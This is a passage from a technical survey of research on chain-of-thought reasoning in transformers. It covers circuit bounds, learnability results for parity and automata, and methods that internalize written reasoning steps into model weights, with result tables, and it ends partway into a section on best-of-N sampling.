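Networks with hints did at least as well as base networks, so the extra labels have some value. On the three serial tasks, networks with a chain always did better than both other kinds, and by a very large margin when they had few layers. On S5, accuracy without a chain was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of five cards. With a chain, a single layer was enough for repeated squaring. On modular addition, shallow networks with hints managed moderately long lists, but networks with a chain did much better on long ones. The scoring did not favour the chain, because Li and colleagues counted a chain as correct only if the network predicted every token in it correctly, which is stricter than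 checking only the final answer.

This agrees with the theory, and the comparison with hints makes it hard to attribute the gain to extra labels alone. But Li and colleagues also conclude that on the three serial tasks transformers "can only express the groundtruth function by using CoT". Training experiments cannot show this, because a network that fails after a million steps may still have enough depth for the task, with suitable weights that training did not find.

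Repeated squaring illustrates the difficulty. The direct-answer networks probably failed on this task because they did not learn a function that a network of moderate size could represent. Repeated squaring is conjectured to be inherently serial when the modulus is a very large product of two primes, but Li and colleagues used single primes below 1,000 and acknowledge that their version does not meet the conjecture's conditions. There are 168 such primes and at most 999 starting numbers for each, so a complete table of answers for a given number of squarings has fewer than 170,000 rows. Training supplied up to 64 million examples. A prime modulus p also allows a shortcut, because the successive powers of a number repeat with a period that divides p − 1.

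## The case from learning: shorter chains can be harder to learn

Even when a network has enough layers for a task, training may not find the right weights. Malach's theory of learning from written steps addresses this problem.

### Each token as input and label

In classical supervised learning, a training example pairs an input with a label, such as a starting number with a final remainder, and omits the steps in between. In autoregressive training, an example is a single string containing the question, the steps and the answer, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The string 3, 9, 81, 97, 16, 54 records five squarings modulo 101. The 81 is a label when the model predicts it from 3 and 9, and part of the input when the model predicts 97. The string thus turns one problem with five dependent steps into five problems with one step each.

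Malach's definition of learnability assumes that some predictor in a given class could have generated all the training strings, each with T tokens after the question. The class is autoregressively learnable if, for any ε and δ, there is a number of strings m(ε, δ) from which an algorithm can find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor that gets every token of the chain right on all but a fraction ε of new questions. Learning is efficient if the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

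During training, the predictor always reads the correct earlier tokens, but in use it reads its own. Malach addresses this difference by induction. If the predictor gets every token right when given the correct earlier ones, then its first token is right, so it predicts the second from correct input, and so on to the end.

He also proves that a chain is learnable if each position has its own predictor and each predictor is learnable by itself. The predictors must be more accurate for the guarantee to cover longer chains. To guarantee that a 1,000-token chain is entirely correct on 99% of questions, each predictor must err on at most one question in 100,000.

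### What a linear predictor can do with a chain

Malach applies this to one of the simplest predictors, a linear predictor over bits. It multiplies each earlier token by a weight, adds up the results, and writes 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. By itself, it cannot compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits a and b is 1.

One intermediate token removes the difficulty. The predictor first writes t, which is 1 if a + b is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. It then writes the answer, which is 1 if a + b − 2t is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. If both bits are 1, t is 1 and the second sum is 0, so the answer is 0. If only one bit is 1, t is 0 and the second sum is 1, so the answer is 1. Both steps use linear sums, and the threshold between them supplies the nonlinearity.

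Malach's Theorem 3.8 generalises the example by showing that a linear predictor that writes T tokens can compute any circuit of T threshold gates, which are majority gates with weighted inputs. As in Li and colleagues' construction, each token gives the value of one gate, so the circuit's depth doesn't matter. Corollary 3.9 extends this to computer programs. If a Turing machine computes a function in time T(n), a linear predictor can efficiently learn to approximate that function from a suitable dataset of strings of length polynomial in T(n).

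The corollary guarantees that a suitable dataset exists, but the strings in it have to spell out the internal computation. Whoever writes them must already have a machine that computes the function and must record what it does at each step, so the learner doesn't have to find the computation. Malach contrasts this with learning from inputs and final outputs alone, where no algorithm can efficiently learn all efficiently computable functions.

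### Length complexity and the parity trade-off

Long worked examples are expensive, and sometimes impossible, to obtain, so Malach introduces a measure of how long they have to be, called length complexity. For a given class of predictors and class of functions, it is the smallest number T such that, for each function, some predictor can compute it in T tokens, including the final answer.

His main example is a harder version of the coin task. The question is a string of n bits, and the answer is the parity of a secret subset that the learner has to discover. The parity is 1 if the subset has an odd number of ones. If each written token can be the parity of at most k earlier tokens, the predictor can split the relevant bits into groups of k, write the parity of each group, and do the same with those parities until one value remains.

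If the answer depends on all 64 bits of a string, combining values in pairs takes 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 63 tokens. A token that combines k values leaves k − 1 fewer to combine, so the tree needs 63/(k − 1) tokens when that is a whole number. But the learner must find out which k values each token combines, and larger groups give it more possibilities to consider.

| Values combined per token | Tokens for 64 bits | Ways to choose that many of 64 bits |
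|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 2,016 |
| 4 | 21 | 635,376 |
| 8 | 9 | about 4.4 billion |

With groups of 64, one token is enough, so no chain remains. A learner that doesn't know the subset then has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ candidates, one for each possible subset of the 64 bits.

The number of candidates matters because a wrong guess gives no clue to the right one. On random bits, a guess that includes one bit too many agrees with the true answer exactly half the time, the same as a guess that includes none of the right bits. A statistical-query learner, which works from averages over the data instead of individual examples, therefore has to test the candidates more or less one by one. Many variants of gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, behave similarly. For such learners, going from 63 tokens to nine multiplies the work per token by about two million.

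A shorter chain need not be harder to learn if its steps suit the predictor. Malach also proves that linear predictors can compute any parity of n bits with a number of tokens proportional to log n. Seven tokens are enough for 64 bits. The first token records whether the number of 1s among the relevant bits has reached 64, the second whether the remainder has reached 32, and the others do the same for 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The last token is then the parity. Because linear predictors are easy to train, this chain is much easier to learn than the nine-token tree, even though it is shorter.

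Second, length complexity counts tokens, not serial steps. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) arranges parity as a tree of pairs, like the shallow circuit for the coin task, so the 63 tokens for 64 bits amount to only six serial steps.

Third, the obstacle is specific to a family of training methods. A program that treats the examples as linear equations modulo 2 can find the secret subset from little more than 64 of them. This method fails if some of the answers are wrong. For parity with noisy answers, *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) gives the running time of the best known algorithm as 2 to a power of order d/log d, where d is the number of bits. Learning becomes tractable again when the examples include the steps.

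### Multiplication and short stories

To test how far simple models get in practice, Malach trained a small network, with 775 million weights and no attention, to multiply two four-digit numbers. Its training strings showed every step of the school method, from splitting each number into digits and place values, through all 16 products of digits, to adding up those products. Each pair of digits to be multiplied was a single token, so the network could look up the product directly.

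In 2023, after 17 hours of training on one graphics processor, the network got 96.9% of 1,000 unseen problems exactly right. Goat, a transformer with 7 billion weights that its developers had fine-tuned for arithmetic, also scored 96.9%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had no such training, scored 1.2% and 5.3%. Malach did not train his network to give the product without the steps, so the experiment doesn't measure what the chain contributed. In principle, multiplication needs no chain, because it is in TC0.

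Malach trained an almost purely linear model with 162 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories in simple words. The model often continued a story in plausible and grammatical English. GPT-4 rated its grammar 6.3 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for a transformer with 1 million weights and 8.0 for one with 33 million. Both experiments support his thesis that much of what language models can do comes from next-token training on suitable data, whatever the architecture.

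### Transformers that could answer at once but do not learn to

In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) isolate learning in a transformer that has enough capacity without the chain, which neither Malach's theorems nor his experiments do. Using the same secret-subset parity, they prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can represent the function without a chain. They then compare how many examples it needs to learn the function with and without the chain.

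In the training data, the chain adds one secret bit at a time. If the bits are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the secret bits are the first, second and fourth, the model writes the running parities 0 and 1, and then the answer 0. Each new token depends on two earlier ones, the last running parity and the next secret bit. Given the running parity, that secret bit is the only original bit correlated with the next token. Gradient descent can use this correlation to direct attention to that bit. Without the chain, when there is more than one secret bit, no single bit is correlated with the answer, so gradient descent has no such correlation to use.

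With the chain, training needs a number of examples roughly proportional to n. Without it, even doing better than guessing takes a number of examples exponential in k, the size of the secret subset. This lower bound applies when the network is too small for training to store much about the examples and training goes through the data only a fixed number of times.

Wen and colleagues found the same difference in experiments with standard transformers. They trained a one-layer network on 100-bit inputs, using fresh examples throughout. When four or more bits affected the answer, the network did not learn to answer directly within the limit of 10 million examples. With a chain, it learned even when 20 to 100 bits affected the answer.

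The result changed when they allowed training data to repeat. They trained networks without a chain on 20-bit inputs, six bits of which affected the answer. After 1,000 passes over 10,000 examples, about 1% of the possible inputs, almost all the networks reached perfect accuracy on new inputs. Networks with a chain needed only five passes. More data did not always help, as a four-layer network learned to answer directly from 50,000 repeated examples but failed with a million. In the successful runs, attention gradually concentrated on a few positions, as it does much sooner with a chain. The chain therefore greatly reduced the training needed for this task, but networks could both learn and perform the task without one.

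Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary reasoning text has a similar structure by giving the language model Qwen2-7B questions from GSM8K, once with worked solutions and once with only the answers. The model's attention was more concentrated when the worked solutions were included. This fits their explanation but does not show that concentrated attention causes better answers.

### What the steps save: examples or computation

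Malach's general theorems allow a different linear predictor at every step of the chain, whereas a language model uses the same weights each time. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies a single predictor that writes every token. It compares training on complete chains with training on final answers alone, and in both cases tests only the final answer.

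If the learner has unlimited time to compute, it needs a number of examples at most proportional to the chain's length T when it sees only final answers, and one that grows no faster than log T when it sees complete chains. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) shows that with complete chains the number doesn't grow with T at all, provided that the class of predictors has finite VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity. It also shows that with final answers alone, nearly anything from no growth to growth proportional to T can occur.

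One of their constructions shows where the saving comes from. Each predictor in the class follows its own infinite sequence of bits. If the text so far matches the beginning of that sequence, the predictor writes the next bit, and otherwise it writes 0. Suppose the sequence starts with 100 zeros followed by 100 unknown bits, and the questions are strings of one to 100 zeros. After 100 steps, each question has a different unknown bit as its final answer, so a learner that has seen only the final answers to half the questions can only guess the rest. A single complete chain from the longest question reveals all 100 bits.

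*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds a similar independence from chain length when examples arrive one at a time. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) and *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) examine whether learning to write a whole chain ever needs more examples than learning to predict one token.

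The larger obstacle is computation, since a requirement that grows at most in proportion to the chain's length would hardly justify the word "cannot". Joshi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn their linear predictors from final answers alone in polynomial time, assuming that threshold circuits of some constant depth are hard to learn. That assumption follows from common cryptographic ones, such as the difficulty of breaking RSA encryption. The result covers every kind of learner, including one that trains a deep transformer. With complete chains, an algorithm can learn the predictors efficiently by solving a system of linear inequalities.

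It also applies within TC0, where the results of Li and colleagues do not rule out absorption. If the assumption holds, then for some functions there are weights that compute the answer without a chain, but no efficient training on questions and answers can find them.

*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) shows that one artificial neuron (a weighted sum followed by a simple non-linear function), reused with the same weights at every step, can simulate any circuit of s gates in a number of steps proportional to s². The earlier construction by Joshi and colleagues took a number of steps that grew exponentially with the circuit's depth.

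The neuron assigns its weights by distance, with one weight for the latest token, another for the one before it, and so on. If four gates took steps 1 to 4, the connections between consecutive gates would all span one step and have to share a weight. Magen and colleagues avoid this by spacing the gates so that every connection spans a different distance. At steps 1, 2, 5 and 7, for example, the six possible connections span 1, 4, 6, 3, 5 and 2 steps, so each has its own weight. The unused steps write zeros.

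In a demonstration, they trained an ordinary image classifier on 45,000 pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection, then trained a single neuron on the classifier's internal values for 4,000 pictures. The neuron agreed with the classifier on about 99.5% of test pictures, and both were right on about 72%. To match the classifier, the neuron had to write out the values of the whole network.

Learning from final answers alone is hard in this setting if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on their existence. Cryptographers can use them to build secret-key functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. A learner that could predict new outputs from old ones would break the encryption. When the learner is also given the intermediate steps, it sees enough of the computation to imitate it.

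### What Malach's paper contributes to the claim

Malach's paper, one of the two that Huang and colleagues cite, shows that a chain can make a very weak predictor powerful, and that shortening the chain can make learning much harder. But the predictors that need the chain in his theorems are linear functions or parities of a few bits. None of the theorems covers a deep transformer that answers without a chain, so they don't show that such a network can't learn the same function.

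The later hardness results do cover deep transformers, but only when training uses questions and final answers alone. A developer who wants to absorb a chain has more to train on, because an existing model already writes the steps and can supply as many worked examples as needed. Those steps can guide training even if the finished model does not write them.

This lets us separate the two roles of a token. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained to solve parity with a chain could only guess when the experimenters erased it, so learning to write the steps had not taught them to solve the task without writing them. Other transformers of the same kind, which received the running parities only as training labels and never as input, solved the task without a chain in 15 of 18 runs. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that transformers can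 also learn parity by having the chain removed in stages.

Parity is a favourable case because it fits within a single pass. On Li and colleagues' three serial tasks, networks trained with the same kind of hints still did worse than networks that could read their steps back. Such hints can help training find a computation that fits within the layers, but they cannot add layers for one that does not fit. Huang and colleagues have to rely on the circuit bounds alone for that part of the claim.

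## The case that written steps can be trained away

Since 2023, researchers have tried to absorb chains of thought into a model's weights in cases where neither the circuit bounds nor the learning results rule this out. They train a model to write its steps, then train it or a second model to answer without them. They call the process internalization and the result an implicit chain of thought. The final model answers about as fast as one trained without chains, but it learned from the intermediate values during training.

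### Copying a teacher's hidden states

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, tried to move the computation in a chain of thought from the written steps into the model's layers. They used distillation, which trains one model to reproduce what another model, the teacher, does with more compute. The training target was the teacher's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer holds at each position.

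The researchers first trained a teacher to write the chain and then the answer. A teacher with L layers that writes T tokens produces an L × T grid of hidden states. They kept one state per layer, moving diagonally from the first layer at the first token towards the last layer at the last token. When the chain had more tokens than the teacher had layers, they skipped tokens at regular intervals. A student network received these states in place of its own and learned to give the answer from them. A third network, the emulator, learned to predict the same states from the question alone, one at each of its layers. The researchers then joined the emulator to the student and fine-tuned the pair on final answers. The pair no longer needed the teacher and could work differently from it.

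The diagonal makes the emulator's task gradually harder. The first state reflects only the start of the chain, and later states reflect more of it, but the emulator has more layers in which to compute them.

Word problems were harder to handle than multiplication because the same problem can have more than one valid chain of steps. If Asumi has 30 history books and 25 literature books, the teacher may write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30, and the two chains leave different hidden states. An emulator that minimises its average error will predict their midpoint, which matches neither. Deng and colleagues therefore had the emulator choose among several candidate states at each layer, one for each token the teacher might have written.

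GPT-2 Medium, a mid-sized version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, scored 2% on multiplying two five-digit numbers after ordinary training on answers and 96% after this procedure. It scored 22% on the word problems in GSM8K. The method needed 808,000 multiplication problems for the first task and 378,000 word problems, most of them written by GPT-4, for the second, in place of GSM8K's original 7,000.

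### Deleting the chain a few tokens at a time

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) soon did better with a simpler method that drops the teacher and the emulator and uses a single model. To multiply 12 by 34, the model first learns to write the partial products 48 and 360 and then the answer 408, all with the digits reversed so that the units come first: 8 4 + 0 6 3, then 8 0 4. The trainers then delete the first 8 from the examples and fine-tune the model to write the rest. Next they delete the 4, then the plus sign, and so on. After six deletions, the model has to write 8 0 4 straight after the question. At each stage, it has to fit only a little more of the calculation into its layers than before.

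The training was fragile because each deletion abruptly changed what the model had to predict. Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer's running statistics after every deletion. In about 2% of cases, they also removed more tokens than scheduled, which gave the model some practice at the next stage. In tests on seven-digit numbers, accuracy fell when they left out either measure, deleted tokens twice as fast, or started deleting from the end of the chain.

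The table shows the percentage of products that GPT-2 Small, with 117 million weights in 12 layers, got exactly right after each kind of training.

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain, written out | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distilled hidden states | 97 | 10 | – | – |
| Chain deleted in stages | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |
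| *Tokens in the full chain* | *46* | *74* | *148* | *246* |

Distillation failed on five-digit multiplication with this network, but staged deletion succeeded with the same number of layers and weights. So the network was deep enough, and the training method caused distillation's failure. Someone who had seen only the second and third rows might have concluded that five-digit multiplication needs a written chain.

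The chain is 246 tokens long mainly because the model writes one token at a time, which is why 12 layers can replace it. The 81 single-digit products in a nine-digit multiplication do not depend on one another, and multiplication as a whole is in TC0. Size can also make up for missing steps. MathGLM-2B, with 2 billion weights, reached 90% on five-digit numbers without a chain.

When GPT-2 Small multiplied eleven-digit numbers without writing any steps, its accuracy was 0. A version trained to skip only part of the chain still scored above 70%, at four times the speed of the version that wrote all of it. Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's limited capacity. The training could also be the cause, as it was for distillation, since multiplying eleven-digit numbers is the same kind of problem as multiplying nine-digit ones.

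On GSM8K the results were much weaker. The table again gives percentages of problems solved.

| Model | Answers only | Chain deleted in stages | Full chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13 | 30 | 41 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17 | 35 | 44 |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion weights) | 28 | 31 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 51 | 68 |

Staged deletion recovered about three-fifths of the chain's benefit for GPT-2 Small, a little over two-fifths for Mistral 7B and almost none for Phi-3. Deng and colleagues point out that Mistral 7B beat GPT-4, which scored 44% without a chain. However, GPT-4 had only five examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. The chains in this dataset are typically about 20 tokens long, so a lack of layers is unlikely to explain Phi-3's result, just as it was unlikely to explain PaLM's.

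### Fine-tuning on the answers alone

The most direct approach is to have a model write out its reasoning for many questions, discard the reasoning, and fine-tune the same model to go straight from each question to its final answer. Yu, Xu, Weston and Kulikov did this in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024). System 2 and System 1 are psychologists' terms for deliberate and automatic thinking.

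The chain here improves the labels but gives the model no intermediate values to learn from. Joshi and colleagues proved that this kind of training cannot learn some functions, if common cryptographic assumptions hold. A large pretrained model may already have most of what it needs for a given task, but the method does not help it learn the rest. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) lists the paper among those that report mixed results on more sophisticated reasoning problems.

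### Why the stages match the layers

Staged deletion worked in practice before anyone could prove it would. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* proves that it works for the parity of k secret bits among n. Bits are +1 or −1 in this version, so the parity is the product of the secret bits.

The chain combines the secret bits in pairs, as in Malach's parity tree. For 16 bits it contains 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 values. Each layer of the network can multiply one pair of numbers at each position. Attention puts half its weight on each of two earlier positions, which gives their average of 1, 0 or −1. A fixed function then maps 1 and −1 to 1, and 0 to −1, which gives the product of the two numbers. The four rounds of pairing therefore need four layers.

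The training removes one round at a time. It replaces the written values with zeros and leaves their positions in the sequence.

| Stage | Written values replaced by zeros | What the next layer learns to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 products of two input bits |
| 2 | 8 | 4 products of those |
| 3 | 12 | 2 products of those |
| 4 | 14 | the answer |

In stage 1, the first layer learns which two input bits belong to each pair. Stage 2 removes the eight pair products from the text, but the first layer already computes them at the same positions, so the second layer can read them there and learn its own pairings. Each stage trains one more layer in this way, so training log₂ k layers takes log₂ k stages. Deleting the values one at a time would take 15 stages instead of four.

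In the proof, each stage is a single training step, followed by rounding the attention weights to whole numbers. Once a layer has the right weights, later stages change them so little that the rounding undoes the change. The number of examples per stage needs to grow only slightly faster than n².

In the accompanying experiment, a four-layer network learned to compute the parity of 16 secret bits out of 30 in 2,000 training steps. Its error jumped at the start of each stage and then fell back to near zero. By the end, the network had 100% accuracy on held-out inputs.

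The proof assumes the network gets a lot of help. Fixed gates determine which positions each layer fills, and a special mask blocks the layer's access to values on the same or a higher level of the tree. The network learns which values to combine, but it doesn't learn to arrange the work as a tree. The paper acknowledges that ordinary reasoning has no ready-made hierarchy for choosing the stages. The blank positions also help by providing room for parallel work, as the dots did in Wei and colleagues' experiment, but this network has learned to use that room.

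This theorem requires another layer each time k doubles, so the number of layers grows with the problem. The bounds of Li and colleagues apply only when the number of layers is fixed, so the two results are compatible, and would be even if parity were not in TC0.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a single layer can also absorb the parity chain. In their simplified network, attention adds up the bits it selects, and a fixed feed-forward part turns an even sum into 0 and an odd one into 1, so the network only has to find the secret bits. The chain consists of running parities, and with each deletion the network learns to add one more secret bit to its sum. This takes k stages but only one layer, and the result is correct for every possible input. The stages in the other proof therefore match the layers because that proof lets a layer combine only two values.

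### Twenty-five steps in four layers

The same paper tests staged deletion on semiautomata, a wider set of problems. A semiautomaton has a finite number of states and moves between them as it reads each input symbol. Most of the experiments use counters, which keep a running total modulo a fixed number, as in Li and colleagues' addition task. The rest use a semiautomaton that tracks the order of three objects as a series of moves rearranges them.

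In the main experiments, four-layer networks had to report the state after 15, 20 or 25 inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues trained them on final states alone, on complete chains, or on chains shortened from the beginning. They ran each configuration from 30 random starting points and counted a run as a success if the network got more than 95% of new sequences right. A counter run used 6.4 million sequences, but a counter modulo 7 has about 10²¹ possible sequences of 25 inputs, so the network could not have memorised them all.

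Training on final states alone failed, while training on complete chains succeeded. Staged deletion often produced networks that gave the final state immediately, even for the rearranged objects, where the order of the moves matters. But results varied between runs: some runs solved the task, while the others did no better than guessing. In one comparison on counters modulo 3, 5 and 7, about a third of the runs succeeded when Tsilivis and colleagues deleted states from the beginning of the chain, and none did when they deleted from the end. They suggest that deleting from the beginning keeps the growing calculation at the same position in the sequence, while deleting from the end moves it at every stage.

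A network could absorb 25 steps by giving each step its own layer or by doing much of the work in parallel. To see which is more likely, Tsilivis and colleagues compared networks of different shapes at three fixed sizes, about 5, 12 and 20 million weights. For a counter modulo 7 with 25 inputs, they used 4, 10 or 25 layers. At the largest size, the feed-forward parts of the 4-layer network were 4,096 units wide, compared with 512 in the 25-layer network. Extra width helped more than extra depth, and the 25-layer networks did poorly even though they had a layer for every step. On some tasks, a single layer was enough.

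This is consistent with the networks having found a parallel method. A simple one exists, because a counter's final state depends only on the sum of its inputs. The comparison is not conclusive, since very deep, narrow networks can be hard to train for other reasons, but it does show that a network can absorb a chain that has more steps than the network has layers.

The networks absorbed counters less often when the modulus was prime (11 or 13) than when it was 14, 15 or 16. A network can count modulo 15 by counting modulo 3 and modulo 5 in parallel and combining the results, but 11 cannot be split up like this. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate a counter over T inputs with a number of layers proportional to log T and a feed-forward width proportional to the sum of the modulus's prime-power factors. That sum is 8 for modulus 15 and 11 for modulus 11. They conjecture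 that this result is linked to the success rates, but it does not explain why the networks did better with 16 than with 11 or 13, because the only prime-power factor of 16 is 16 itself.

### What happens on unfamiliar inputs

Tsilivis and colleagues trained the networks on inputs in which every symbol was equally likely, then also tested them on sequences of the same length in which large numbers were more common. Networks that wrote their steps lost little or no accuracy. Those that had absorbed the steps failed much more often, and in two runs that the paper follows in detail, performance on the unfamiliar inputs fell progressively as more of the chain was removed. Greater depth reduced these failures for counters modulo 2 but not for counters modulo 3 and 5.

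For a counter modulo 7, 25 equally likely symbols add up to 75 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The altered sequences add up to about 120, a total that hardly ever occurs in training. A network that adds one input at a time and takes the remainder each time never handles a number above 12, whatever the total. But a network that works from the total must have learned the remainder of every total it receives, including these rare ones. Tsilivis and colleagues similarly suspect that the feed-forward part has to learn the remainder of a sum of many numbers, and that uniformly drawn examples do not teach it to do so reliably.

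*Learning through Internalization* defines internalization strictly as giving the same answer as the original step-by-step procedure on every input, only faster. The paper acknowledges that its networks failed to meet that standard. They do meet a looser definition, which requires about the same average error on inputs like those in training. The paper cites a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues that found similar overfitting to particular patterns when language models absorbed arithmetic reasoning.

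Training on chains of all lengths at once avoids part of the problem. Tsilivis and colleagues added a token to each question specifying the answer's length, and mixed full, shortened and missing chains throughout training. The network could then answer directly or write out every step. When it wrote every step, it again handled unfamiliar inputs better, unlike the networks trained by staged deletion.

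None of these tests varied the length of the problem. The automaton networks always read the number of inputs they had trained on, and Deng and colleagues' multiplication networks worked only with numbers of one fixed length. The results show that a network can absorb a procedure for problems of a given size, but they don't show that the procedure carries over to larger ones.

### Word problems with five hidden steps

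The best recent scores on ordinary word problems come from a method that returns to distillation. Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026), in *LoRi*, found that a teacher's hidden states, across all the layers and tokens of a chain, vary mainly along a few directions. They therefore trained the student to match the teacher's average state and the way its states vary along those directions, rather than copy each state, so the method works for chains of any length. A second loss term aligns the two models just before they give the answer. Accuracy stopped improving after about 128 distillation examples.

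The table compares models fine-tuned to answer directly, models trained with LoRi, and models fine-tuned to write a chain, as percentages of problems solved.

| Model | GSM8K: direct | LoRi | Chain | GSM8K-Hard: direct | LoRi | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 31.5 | 50.0 | 52.3 | 7.4 | 15.2 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 25.1 | 63.5 | 67.3 | 5.6 | 24.8 | 30.3 |
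| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 30.9 | 54.9 | 58.4 | 7.1 | 13.9 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 41.7 | 70.0 | 74.9 | 10.5 | 21.9 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 39.5 | 79.3 | 76.6 | 9.8 | 26.1 | 34.3 |

On GSM8K, the written chain beats LoRi by at most five points, and for the largest model LoRi does better. On SVAMP, a collection of simpler word problems, LoRi beat the chain for four of the five models. The chain's lead is largest on GSM8K-Hard, where it reaches 10.6 points for the 3-billion-weight Llama, about half of the chain's benefit. Gao and colleagues made GSM8K-Hard in 2022 by putting larger numbers into GSM8K questions, which makes each calculation harder without adding many steps. The gap may therefore have more to do with long arithmetic than with long reasoning, although Solgi and colleagues describe the collection as requiring more complex multi-step reasoning.

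These scores are weaker evidence for absorption than they appear, because the LoRi models do not answer in one pass. They first run five hidden steps in sequence, each using the results of the earlier ones, so some serial computation remains, although nobody can read it. Accuracy rose as Solgi and colleagues increased the number of hidden steps from two to five and then levelled off, which suggests that the steps help the models reach correct answers.

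Methods that leave no extra steps still do much worse on these problems. In Solgi and colleagues' comparison on the 1-billion-weight Llama, a method listed only as "iCoT", probably staged deletion, scored 19.0% on GSM8K, compared with 30.9% for the same model fine-tuned on answers alone. The best single-pass result on word problems in these experiments is still Mistral 7B's 51%, compared with 68% when it uses a chain.

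### Which results could count against the theorems

Whether any of this conflicts with the circuit bounds depends on the tasks.

| Task | Parallel shortcut | Length of problem | Inputs in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Yes, in TC0 | Fixed, up to 9 digits | Like those in training |
| Parity of secret bits | Yes, in TC0 | Fixed, 16 of 30 bits in the larger experiment | Like those in training; the proof for one layer covers all inputs |
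| Counters; three objects | Yes, in TC0 | Fixed, up to 25 steps | Good on familiar inputs, worse on unfamiliar ones |
| Word problems | Not a formal class, but few dependent steps | Short | Some from other collections |

The theorems allow a shallow network to absorb all the formal tasks, so it would not be surprising if one did. The task of rearranging three objects is the closest to Li and colleagues' card-shuffling problem, but that problem is complete for NC1 only with at least five objects. Even with five, 25 shuffles could be combined in pairs in only about five rounds.

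More successes of this kind would therefore do little to challenge the theoretical bounds. Longer multiplications, parity over more bits and automata with more steps would be useful engineering, but the theory already permits them. It also permits success when developers add layers as the chain gets longer, or when a network works only at one length and on typical inputs. Hidden steps that run in sequence are consistent with the bounds too, because they add the serial computation that a single pass lacks.

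Challenging the bounds would require a task with no known parallel shortcut, such as repeated squaring with a modulus too large to factor. A network with a fixed number of layers would have to keep answering correctly in one pass as the number of steps grew far beyond that number. A finite experiment cannot refute a theorem about unlimited lengths, but success would cast doubt on the conjectures behind the bounds, or at least show that the bounds take effect only at lengths too great to matter.

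The theorems could also be correct but matter little in practice. Current reasoning models write thousands of tokens on difficult mathematics and programming problems. If trainers could remove these chains completely and the models stayed as accurate in a single pass, even on problems longer than those in training, inherently serial problems would be rare in ordinary use. The chains in these experiments had at most a few hundred tokens, and removing them completely reduced accuracy on word problems in every model that Deng and colleagues tried.

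## The case that best-of-N sampling can be absorbed into weights

Huang and colleagues contrast the serial computation of a chain of thought with the parallel computation of best-of-N sampling. Several groups have trained models so that a single sample is about as good as the best of many. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) describe this kind of fine-tuning as a way to do the search once, during training, instead of repeating it for each question.

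### The probability that an answer wins

A language model that draws its tokens at random gives every possible answer some probability. Best-of-N sampling gives the same answers different probabilities, which Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive exactly. Take one answer, and assume that no two answers have the same score. Let a be the chance that a single draw is no better than this answer (it may be the answer itself), and let b be the chance that a draw is worse. All N draws are no better with probability aᴺ. The answer then wins, unless all N draws are worse, which means that the model never drew it. Therefore

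P(the answer wins) = aᴺ − bᴺ

The table applies this formula to a model with only three possible answers to a question. The figures are percentages.

| Answer | One draw | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20 | 59.0 | 97.2 |
| Fair | 50 | 40.2 | 2.8 |
| Poor | 30 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

For the fair answer, a is 0.8 and b is 0.3, so its chance of winning with four draws is 0.8⁴ − 0.3⁴, or about 0.40. The poor answer almost never wins, because the model would have to draw it all four times. Sessa and colleagues also write the formula as the answer's original probability times aᴺ⁻¹ times a factor between 1 and N. Since aᴺ⁻¹ is never above 1, best-of-N sampling can multiply any answer's probability by at most N.

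Often a scorer only separates right answers from wrong ones. If it does so perfectly, best-of-N sampling fails only when all N draws are wrong. A model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time fails 16 times in a row with probability 0.9¹⁶, or 18.5%, so best-of-16 sampling succeeds 81.5% of the time. Four draws give 34.4%, and 64 give 99.9%. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, work out the whole distribution for this case, in which many answers have the same score. With 16 draws, the right answers share the 81.5% in proportion to their original probabilities, and the wrong answers share the remaining 18.5% in the same way.

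### How far the winners are from the original model

The usual measure of how much one distribution differs from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it is the average, over winning answers, of the logarithm of the answer's new probability divided by its old one. For best-of-N sampling it is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

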